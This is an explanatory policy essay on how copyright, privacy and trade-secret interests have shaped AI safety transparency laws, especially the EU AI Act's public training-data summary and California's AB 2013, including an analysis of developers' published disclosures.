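# How copyright, privacy and trade-secret interests reshape AI safety transparency rules

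## What are AI safety transparency rules, and who else has a stake in them?

An AI transparency rule is a legal duty to give information about an AI model to the public, a regulator, an auditor or a business customer. Safety transparency rules cover what the model can do, how its developer tested it and what has gone wrong since release. Much of this disclosure began voluntarily, with the largest developers publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they test for and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that some developers were not reporting consistently or in enough detail, and made the practice compulsory.

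Other groups want different things from transparency laws. Authors and record companies want to find out whether a developer trained a model on their works. Privacy advocates want to protect the people whose details are in the training data. Developers want to keep valuable knowledge from competitors. All of these interests are legitimate, and any of them can change what a safety rule requires.

### The laws in dispute

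The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

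California has two relevant laws. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk and applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AB 2013 deals with training data and should not be judged as a safety law, because its stated goal is to help consumers compare AI systems and decide how much confidence to place in them (Jones Day, *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, 2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged AB 2013 in federal court. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that the court denied the challenge in March and that xAI is appealing.

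New York and Illinois have built on SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, assigns implementation to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first audits are set for 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

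| Law | Signed or adopted | Who receives the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | AI Office and national authorities; business customers; the public | Duties in application since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | 28 September 2024 | The public | In force since 1 January 2026; xAI's appeal pending |
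| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | The public; the state Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | The public; the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | The public; the state emergency agency and Attorney General; an independent auditor | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

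### What a reader needs in order to judge safety

Test results matter most, provided the reader also learns how the testers got them. A report that a model refused to help with a bioweapon means little if the testers tried only a few obvious requests. The reader also needs to know what safeguards the developer has put in place and what incidents have occurred despite them.

Some facts about training data belong on the same list. If a developer removed documents about making pathogens before training, the model is less able to supply dangerous information, and an outsider would want to know what the filter targeted and how well it worked. Overlap between training data and tests matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how little a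 developer could disclose and still meet each goal of data transparency. They think a description of the data processing would be enough for a bare assurance that there is no overlap, but to check, someone must be able to ask whether particular test questions were in the dataset. They also warn against expecting too much from facts about data. Developers can correct for a flawed dataset during training, so a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. I would extend their point to safety generally, because facts about data help readers interpret test results but are a poor substitute for them.

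Public disclosures reach the most people but contain the least detail. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework, which covers matters such as its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and incident response plans. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Researchers and journalists can use these documents to judge whether the framework is coherent and whether the company appears to have followed it, though a summary will rarely contain enough detail to repeat a test. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, sees the purpose of publication as letting outsiders hold a developer to its own framework.

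Regulators can receive more because the law can bind them to confidentiality. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists documentation that developers must keep ready and hand over on request, including the design of the training process, the provenance and filtering of the data, and the computing power used. For systemic-risk models, it adds evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers also report incidents to regulators first. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while Illinois allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so the public will see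 only anonymised annual totals and summaries.

An auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Besides the company's public framework, the auditor needs internal records, such as the test logs behind a published result or the minutes of the decision to release a model.

Business customers need to know where a model fails, for example when they build a medical assistant on it. The AI Act entitles them to information that gives a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum contents in the EU AI Act's *Annex XII* include the type, provenance and curation of the training data, not evaluation results. In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the duty to inform customers is subject to the protection of trade secrets, whereas regulators receive trade secrets and must keep them confidential.

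### Copyright, privacy and trade secrets

Copyright holders cannot sue over the use of a work, or sell a licence for it, if they do not know that a developer used it. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), counts more than forty lawsuits against AI companies in the United States and explains why training data is hard to obtain. Companies claim it as a trade secret, and court-ordered disclosure is expensive and comes only after a claimant has decided to sue. Some data may no longer exist. Matulionyte quotes Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç, who report that legal departments tell commercial developers to "mine everything and then destroy the training material". An auditor checking whether training data overlaps with safety tests would also miss anything that had been destroyed.

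The strength of copyright holders' claims depends on where the holders are. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of content, and the AI Act treats model training as covered by it. Rights holders can opt their works out of commercial training, and a developer that trains on those works anyway infringes copyright. Article 53 of the Act therefore requires developers to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs.

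The United States has no equivalent opt-out, and the dispute there is about fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In 2025 two federal judges in California, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found training to be fair use on the facts before them. Both left room for the opposite result. The *Bartz* judge did not extend fair use to copies downloaded from pirate sites for multiple uses, and the *Kadrey* judge suggested that proof of harm to the market for the authors' works would have changed the outcome. The legal scholars Sag, Samuelson and Sprigman argue that if training is fair use, rights holders have no legitimate interest in knowing what went into it. Matulionyte accepts the logic but replies that training probably does infringe in many jurisdictions, at least in some cases, so rights holders still have a legitimate interest.

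Even if copyright holders get the disclosure they demand, it may do little for safety. They need to know whether a particular book or song was in the dataset, and Shen and colleagues find that no current policy requires that kind of access. A safety evaluator could also use a tool for searching the dataset to look for test questions, but a list of licensed publishers would not show how a model behaves.

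Privacy law protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A developer that copies large parts of the web will collect a lot of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for using such data and to tell people what they will use it for. Privacy interests can favour more disclosure, because people may want to know whether a model learned from their data, but they can also favour less, because publishing the dataset would expose everyone in it.

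Trade-secret law covers more of the information that safety readers need than copyright or privacy law does. Hattingh describes a two-part test, whose details vary between federal and state law. First, the information must not be publicly known, and the firm must treat it as secret, for instance through security measures and confidentiality agreements. Second, the information must have commercial value because it is secret, and that value would fall if a competitor learned it.

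Much of what an AI company has and knows could qualify as a trade secret. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are an obvious candidate. Hattingh adds architecture, training data, computing resources, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability might count. A safety test might count too. If a rival could copy an efficient new test once it knew the basic idea, the developer might lawfully withhold the whole procedure. Many such claims would fail in court, but few get there, and until a judge rules, the company has every reason to assume its claim is valid.

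These groups differ in how much stake they have in safety. A record label has little or none. Privacy advocates have more of a stake in Europe, where the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, than in California, where a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The strongest stake belongs to the developers that the safety rules regulate, who make most of the trade-secret claims, run the tests and would answer for an accident. They also have a motive that a novelist lacks, since a claim of secrecy can hide weak testing as easily as a good invention.

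### Four effects, and how to show a cause

These interests can narrow, redirect, delay or strengthen a rule. A narrowed rule covers fewer developers, fewer facts or less detail. For example, New York's final act omits the outside audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A redirected rule serves a different reader or purpose, as when the EU's public summary of training data came to serve copyright holders. As an example of delay, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus amendments moved the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A strengthened rule demands more or adds ways to check compliance, as when Illinois added yearly audits to a framework borrowed from California and New York.

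Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the aims of the Omnibus delay as reducing the regulatory burden and addressing acknowledged implementation problems. These stated aims may be incomplete, but a claim that corporate secrecy was behind the delay needs evidence beyond the fact that the delay might benefit it.

The best evidence of influence comes from comparing successive drafts, finding out who asked for the change, and ruling out other explanations. A lobbying letter is strong evidence if the next draft adopts its proposed wording. General opposition to a bill is weak evidence because an opponent may object to ten provisions and see one changed for someone else's reasons.

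New York's RAISE bill had apparently lost its audit requirement by September 2025, when Hattingh compared the state bills and found audit requirements only in those of Illinois and Michigan. The 2026 amendment therefore came too late to be the cause, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes it as bringing the act closer to California's law, which does not require audits. Developers may have objected to letting outsiders see their records, or to the expense. Deciding between these explanations would require a letter, testimony or a negotiator's account from the first half of 2025.

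## How did the EU's training-data summary come to serve copyright holders?

Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Parliament first drafted this requirement in 2023 as a copyright rule. The final text broadened the summary's intended audience beyond copyright holders and gave developers some protection for their trade secrets, but safety was never the summary's main purpose.

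### The wording from 2021 to 2024

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of those systems would have to document their training data, including "the provenance of those data sets", and show the documents to regulators. The aim was to protect safety and fundamental rights. For example, an inspector investigating a hiring tool that kept rejecting women could find out what data it had learned from. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models and did not require anyone to publish anything about training data.

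OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working out its position, and lawmakers turned their attention to the large models behind such products. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a clause that would require providers of generative models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". An April 2023 article from The Verge, reproduced by techyes, had called the disclosure rule a late addition to the draft and mentioned lawsuits over scraped training data, particularly in the art world. Copyright holders had a reason to want the rule, but that does not prove they supplied the wording.

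Parliament dealt with safety in other clauses of the same text. Providers of foundation models, then the term for general-purpose models, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They would also have to check whether their data sources were suitable and free of bias, a safety rule that Parliament kept separate from the copyright summary.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text, which became law in June 2024. Article 53(1)(d) itself no longer mentions copyright and requires a summary "about the content used for training". The duty now covers all training content, whether or not it is under copyright, and applies to all general-purpose models.

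Copyright reappears in Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts and regulators read the Act. Under the recital, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights. The same sentence protects developers by requiring "due account" of trade secrets and a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

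Technology companies lobbied hard during these negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that they had disproportionate access to officials, often at the top level, and used it to resist or minimise regulation of foundation models. This is evidence of pressure on the rules as a whole, but it does not show that any company asked for the trade-secret wording in Recital 107. Companies did have a stake in limiting disclosure. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

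Some people saw a use for the summary beyond serving copyright holders. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argued in a policy brief that auditing and benchmarking large models depend on data transparency, and that Recital 107 puts this principle into practice. The brief came out after lawmakers had settled the text, so it is better evidence of what advocates hoped for from the summary than of what lawmakers intended.

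The Act's structure is also evidence against the summary having a safety purpose. Developers must publish a summary for every general-purpose model, however weak. This applies even to open-source developers, most of whom the Act exempts from other documentation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the interests that the summary should serve, including copyright, data protection, consumer rights, non-discrimination, research and fair competition. Safety comes up only under research, where the notice mentions "potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

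The summary is therefore a weak example of redirection. Lawmakers required a public document for people with rights to enforce without removing any safety duty, and regulators kept their own right to training-data documentation.

### The dispute over the template

Article 53 left the meaning of "sufficiently detailed" to a template that the Commission's AI Office had to write. The office consulted from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. According to the explanatory notice, the final version also takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers, rights holders' organisations, academics and public authorities.

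Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published a blueprint for the template before the consultation opened. It covered the data's overall composition and diversity, the individual datasets and their sources, and the steps a developer had taken to filter or anonymise the data.

Rights holders wanted more detail about individual works. In a report to the French government's advisory council on copyright, Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) proposed a template that even included a list of the content used. When the AI Office presented its preliminary version of the template in early 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May expected it to become "another key battleground" between developers and rights holders.

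Developers objected on grounds of secrecy. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, as arguing that trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs". The group worried that developers would have to publish the exact content used to train a model.

Open Future replied that the law required a summary, which would not let a competitor reconstruct the data. It also argued that a dataset anyone can download is not secret, so it cannot be a trade secret under EU law. Even a genuine trade secret can be disclosed if EU or national law requires it in the public interest. Open Future wanted companies to substantiate each trade-secret claim for each category of information.

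This argument is persuasive for the names of public datasets but weaker for the overall mix of sources. EU law can protect a particular combination of parts even when each part is public, and a developer's choice of sources and proportions may be one. The Commission's template roughly follows this distinction. It requires the names of large public datasets but leaves out what the notice calls the "exact mix and composition" of the sources.

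In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future recognised much of its own work in the result. The notice uses Open Future's list of legitimate interests, and the template follows its classification of data sources and covers every stage of training. But the template requires less detail, accepting broad ranges where the blueprint called for precise figures on size and composition.

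### What the template requires

The first part of the form covers the model and the overall size of its training data. Developers tick one of three size ranges for each type of data (text, images, audio or video). For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so one model could have 10,000 times as much training text as another in the same range. Developers must also give the latest date of data collection and describe the languages in the data.

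The second part deals with sources, and the detail varies a great deal between them:

- **Public datasets.** Developers must name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 percent of all the public data they used for that modality. A general description is enough for the rest.
- **Licensed data.** They need only state whether they have licences from rights holders, and for which modalities.
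- **Other private datasets.** They must name these only if the datasets are publicly known. Otherwise they describe the type of content, for example whether it includes personal data.
- **Scraped data.** They must give the names and behaviour of their crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the dates of collection, the kinds of site visited and a list of the main domain names.
- **User data.** They must state whether they trained on it and which of their services it came from.
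- **Synthetic data.** They must name the AI models that generated it if those models are on the market, and describe the others.

A final category covers everything else, such as scanned books or examples written by paid experts, and a narrative description is enough.

The Commission asks for little detail about licensed data on the grounds that the rights holders signed the contracts and already know what was licensed. This makes sense if the summary is meant for copyright holders. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model was trained on a publisher's virology journals is not a party to those contracts, and will learn from the summary only that the developer licensed some text.

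The domain list is the most detailed requirement. Developers must name the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* uses FineWeb, a public dataset with pages from 4 million domains, as an example. A large company that had scraped the same sites itself would have to name 400,000 domains. A small or medium-sized company could name only the top 1,000, which hold 13 percent of FineWeb's pages.

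MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. Someone could read it as covering only the sites that supply the top 10 percent of the content. A list of fewer than 1,000 domains would then be enough, based on FineWeb's page counts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports a reading that requires a longer list, because in it the Commission promises rights holders the "top 10% of all domains".

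Developers also do not have to name any of the sites in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation compiles and many developers use. The archive counts as a public dataset because the developers did not crawl the sites themselves. When a developer does its own crawling, owners of sites below the cut-off can ask the developer whether it used their content, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer.

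In the third part, on data processing, developers must describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The form expressly excludes other choices about data, including those meant to make the model more capable.

### Filling in the form for an invented model

Suppose a large company releases a model called Heron in the EU. It trained Heron on 12 trillion tokens of text, 8 trillion of them from public datasets, and on 600 million images. The table shows what the company did and the least it could publish under the template.

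| Part of the form | What the company did | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 trillion tokens of text, 600 million images | "More than 10 trillion tokens"; "1 million to 1 billion images" |
| Public datasets | Used Common Crawl, a large code collection and a set of 200,000 novels | Names and links for the first two; "English fiction, including copyright-protected text" for the novels |
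| Licensed data | Licensed a newspaper archive and a set of virology journals | "Yes", text |
| Other private data | Bought posts from a health forum through a broker | "Text, including personal data, in English and German" |
| Scraped data | Crawled 2 million domains over two years | Crawler name, dates, kinds of site and 200,000 domain names |
| User data | Trained on chats with its assistant | "Yes", the name of the assistant, text |
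| Synthetic data | Trained on answers from a competitor's model | The name of the competitor's model |
| Processing | Honoured opt-outs, removed abuse images and filtered out papers on making pathogens more dangerous | Its opt-out policy and how it removes abuse images |

A photographer's website will be on the list if it ranks 150,000th by volume, but not if it ranks 250,000th. A listing is useful because it shows that the company scraped the site and used its content, though not which pictures it took. A photographer whose site isn't listed has to ask the company, which can choose whether to answer.

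The novelists are worse off. Their 200,000 books come to roughly 20 billion tokens, or 0.25 percent of the public text data. This is far below the 3 percent threshold, so the company can leave the collection unnamed, even though it contains only fiction and every author in it might have a claim. The AI Office will not check whether a particular work is in the data. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, rights holders still have to prove in court that the developer used their work and infringed their rights.

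A privacy regulator would learn from Heron's form that the company trained on users' chats and on private data about individuals, and might recognise social networks among the domain names. It would not learn who sold the forum posts, how many people they concern or what legal basis the company claims for using them. The regulator would have to use its own powers to find that out. According to the notice, the summary does not replace the information that data protection law already requires.

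A safety evaluator would learn less from the summary. The most useful entry is the name of the competitor's model, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up its faults. The evaluator could also search the named public datasets for test questions. But the summary leaves out the two facts that matter most for biological risk. A "yes" covers the virology journals without naming them, and the pathogen filter does not appear because the papers it removed were legal. The company could describe the filter in an optional box.

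A longer list of sources would not fully solve this problem. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why a developer put it there. For example, outsiders do not know how the large companies' crawlers choose which pages to collect, and research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English.

### What developers have published

The summary duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and described its training data in a single sentence. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprinted that sentence in December alongside similarly short passages from Google and Mistral, and found that none came close to what the template requires. All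 three companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which refers to the duty.

Little had changed by the following spring. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They graded five summaries from other developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed.

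Blankvoort and colleagues concluded that if small open-source teams can fill in the form, well-funded companies can too. That is fair with regard to effort, but the small teams also had less to disclose. Maynard, who compiles the published forms in a dataset, found that neither the Apertus team nor the SmolLM3 team used its own crawler, licensed data, other private datasets or user data. Meta, OpenAI and xAI report using all four. Neither small team had to produce a domain list.

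The large companies began to publish their summaries when enforcement was close. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026, the day the model came out. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and thought that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary.

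The lab's count has since doubled. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. Fourteen of those 46 models are Google's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is also among them, although GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary. The 46 now include models from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, as well as MiniMax.

The lab grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) define transparency in *Methodology* as clear, structured, accurate and consistent information, and usefulness as whether the people concerned can understand the training process and act on what they read. Academics assign these grades, which do not determine whether a summary is lawful. Gahntz, one of the graders, also worked on the Open Future and Mozilla blueprint and so had argued for a stricter form than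 the one developers had to fill in.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
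| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The domain list shows most clearly how developers have treated the template. The lab found in its August review that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a month later, lists kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The domain entry in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions technical documentation and maths sites, and says domains "such as .com, .org, and .net are included".

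The developers have a small excuse in the explanatory notice, which describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". A paragraph about kinds of site fits that description. But the form's own instructions ask for a list of domain names and give "example.com" as the model. A photographer cannot tell from an entry like ".com" whether her own website was used.

Other answers are just as hard to use. The question about licences from rights holders allows only yes or no, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and noted that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public content. It lists its crawling dates as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, starting more than two years before the company was founded. Presumably this period covers archives that someone else collected, but the form does not explain the dates.

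The summaries do contain some real information. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, which a safety evaluator would want to know about Heron. Anthropic names only broad types of model as sources of its synthetic data, but does disclose that part of its training data comes from "acquired physical texts". Both companies say almost nothing about filtering dangerous material. OpenAI repeatedly states that it filtered data for "quality and safety", but does not describe what the safety filter removed. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores Anthropic's entry on public datasets at 18 percent for completeness because the entry identifies no individual dataset other than Common Crawl.

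Open Future has suggested that companies initially held back because none wanted to be the first to publish a full summary. It also suspects that complete lists would look nearly identical, because every large developer has collected nearly all the public data it could reach. If so, a list of domains would reveal little that is useful to a competitor, and the trade-secret objection to it would be weak. Nobody can test that suspicion until at least two developers publish their lists. Companies may also have held back because they feared copyright lawsuits, which would make them reluctant to name their sources even if every competitor already knew them.

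Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August 2026 that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included developers that had published no training-data summary.

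## Why does California's training-data law reveal so little?

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI responded with about 250 words covering all its models. The EU gives developers a form to fill in, but AB 2013 has no form, names no regulator and doesn't define the "high-level summary" it requires. Legislators settled on a summary to protect trade secrets, but the first draft already lacked a form and a regulator. Copyright lawsuits have since given developers a strong reason to reveal as little as the wording allows.

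### How the bill changed in 2024

Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill on 31 January 2024 to help consumers judge AI products. The first draft, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), applied to every kind of AI and required "a description of each dataset". Developers would have had to give each dataset's source or owner, define its categories of data, say when they collected and used it, and say whether they had bought it, licensed it or found it in the public domain. They would also have had to disclose any use of synthetic data.

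| Date in 2024 | Change | Who made it, and who had wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Added the number of data points, sample values, copyright status, personal and consumer information, and a description of data cleaning; exempted security tools | Irwin; privacy groups supported the bill |
| 2 May | Replaced "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets" | Assembly privacy committee; the Chamber of Commerce had raised trade secrets |
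| 17 June | Allowed "general ranges" for the number of data points; exempted aircraft operation and national security systems | Irwin; industry had called the bill too burdensome |
| 19 August | Limited the law to generative AI; dropped sample values, dates of last use and the description of cleaning | Senate floor amendments; an industry coalition had wanted a narrower definition of AI |

The bill gained new items in April before it shrank. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, supported the bill because it believed people should be able to understand how companies might use their personal information. The April additions fit that concern, but Plural's *Generative artificial intelligence*, a page that tracks the bill's progress, records them as the bill author's own amendments. No privacy group asks for them in the available letters.

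There is better evidence about why the bill's requirement changed from a description to a summary. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that each required fact might be harmless alone, but competitors might combine them to infer exactly what data a developer had used. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill did not protect trade secrets. Its representative Ronak Daylami told the committee that a developer's selection of datasets is "itself proprietary", according to San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*. But the committee saw no reason to give the industry a broad exemption for existing products or a clause ruling out private lawsuits.

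By June the California Labor Federation had joined the bill's supporters because it wanted the public to know what data had trained the systems that decide whom to hire or assess how well employees work. The August amendments removed many of those systems from the bill. A hiring tool that only scores applicants does not generate text or images, so its developer does not have to publish anything. An industry coalition that included the trade group TechNet had asked the Senate to limit the bill to high-risk AI, which would probably have covered such tools but excluded many chatbots.

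The August amendments also made smaller cuts, which can be seen by comparing the June version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) with the final law in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The June version required developers to provide "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data. The final law requires them to state only whether there was any, and its purpose. This was probably the worst loss for safety in the bill's history. A description might have revealed that a developer removed papers on making pathogens, and how it found them, but a developer can now answer that it processed the data to improve quality.

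Opposition to the bill declined as its requirements weakened. The Assembly first passed it by 56 votes to 8 and approved the final version by 75 to 0. The governor signed it on 28 September.

### What the companies published

The final law lists twelve items. The table shows them next to the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| Item in the law | OpenAI's answer |
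|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers; no names |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Any copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
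| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Partners provide access to some data; no mention of purchases or licences |
| 7. Personal information | "May include" |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | "May include" |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
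| 11. Dates of first use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI touches on nearly every item in California's law but tells the reader almost nothing. One of its answers is also hard to reconcile with its later EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, which says its crawled data dates from March 2013.

Google's statement is just as short and covers all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Shen and colleagues, whose paper on data transparency includes a case study of AB 2013, point out that Google is more direct than OpenAI about personal and consumer information. Google acknowledges that some of its datasets include it, while OpenAI writes that its data "may include" it.

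Anthropic wrote the longest document and answered the items one by one. According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it uses a general-purpose web crawler and that personal information is "incidentally" present in internet data. It did not name any datasets either.

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston checked Anthropic's answers against the law and found that several fell short. Anthropic gave the size of its data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had used 15 trillion to train Llama 3 in 2024. It referred readers to its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, for the dates of collection, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 does not contain them. Johnston could find no dates of first use in the disclosure or the card. He also ran the disclosure through an AI detector, which classified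 all of it as machine-written. The omissions matter more than that, though Johnston thinks the disclosure may still be the best among Anthropic's peers.

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Johnston found no clear mention of this in the California document, which refers only to web crawling and commercial arrangements with third parties. Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 does mention physical texts, and the EU template's catch-all category makes such a source harder to omit.

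### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like AB 2013 can fail in three ways. The first is a specification gap, where the information the law requires is not enough to achieve its goal. They distinguish between describing data and giving access to it. Access can mean asking whether a particular item is in the dataset (a membership query), seeing a sample, or seeing everything. The table lists the least disclosure they think would serve some common goals, and its last column compares that with what AB 2013 requires.

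| Goal | Least disclosure needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data includes personal information | A description of the data and how the developer collected it | Mostly |
| Find out whether your own name is in it | Membership query | No |
| Find out whether your own work is in it | Membership query | No |
| Check whether the data represents the population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
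| Get an assurance that test questions are not in the data | A description of the processing | Only whether processing took place, and why |
| Check that assurance | Membership query | No |
| Choose a product whose makers paid data workers fairly | Details about the workers and their pay | No |

AB 2013 best serves the goal legislators discussed most, which was telling consumers in general terms what went into a product. Even perfect answers to all twelve items would not give a novelist or a safety evaluator the fact they need. Johnston similarly objects that the law requires developers to disclose when they first used their data, but not whether the data included information about biological weapons or material from the tests used to evaluate the model.

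The second gap is in enforcement. Shen and colleagues compare AI summaries with US nutrition labels, which are often held up as a model for them. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of foods and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random testing, and in the decade to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 is in a weaker position because it gives no agency the job of checking. The likely route for enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect the penalty. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, October 2026) still described enforcement by this route as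 "potential".

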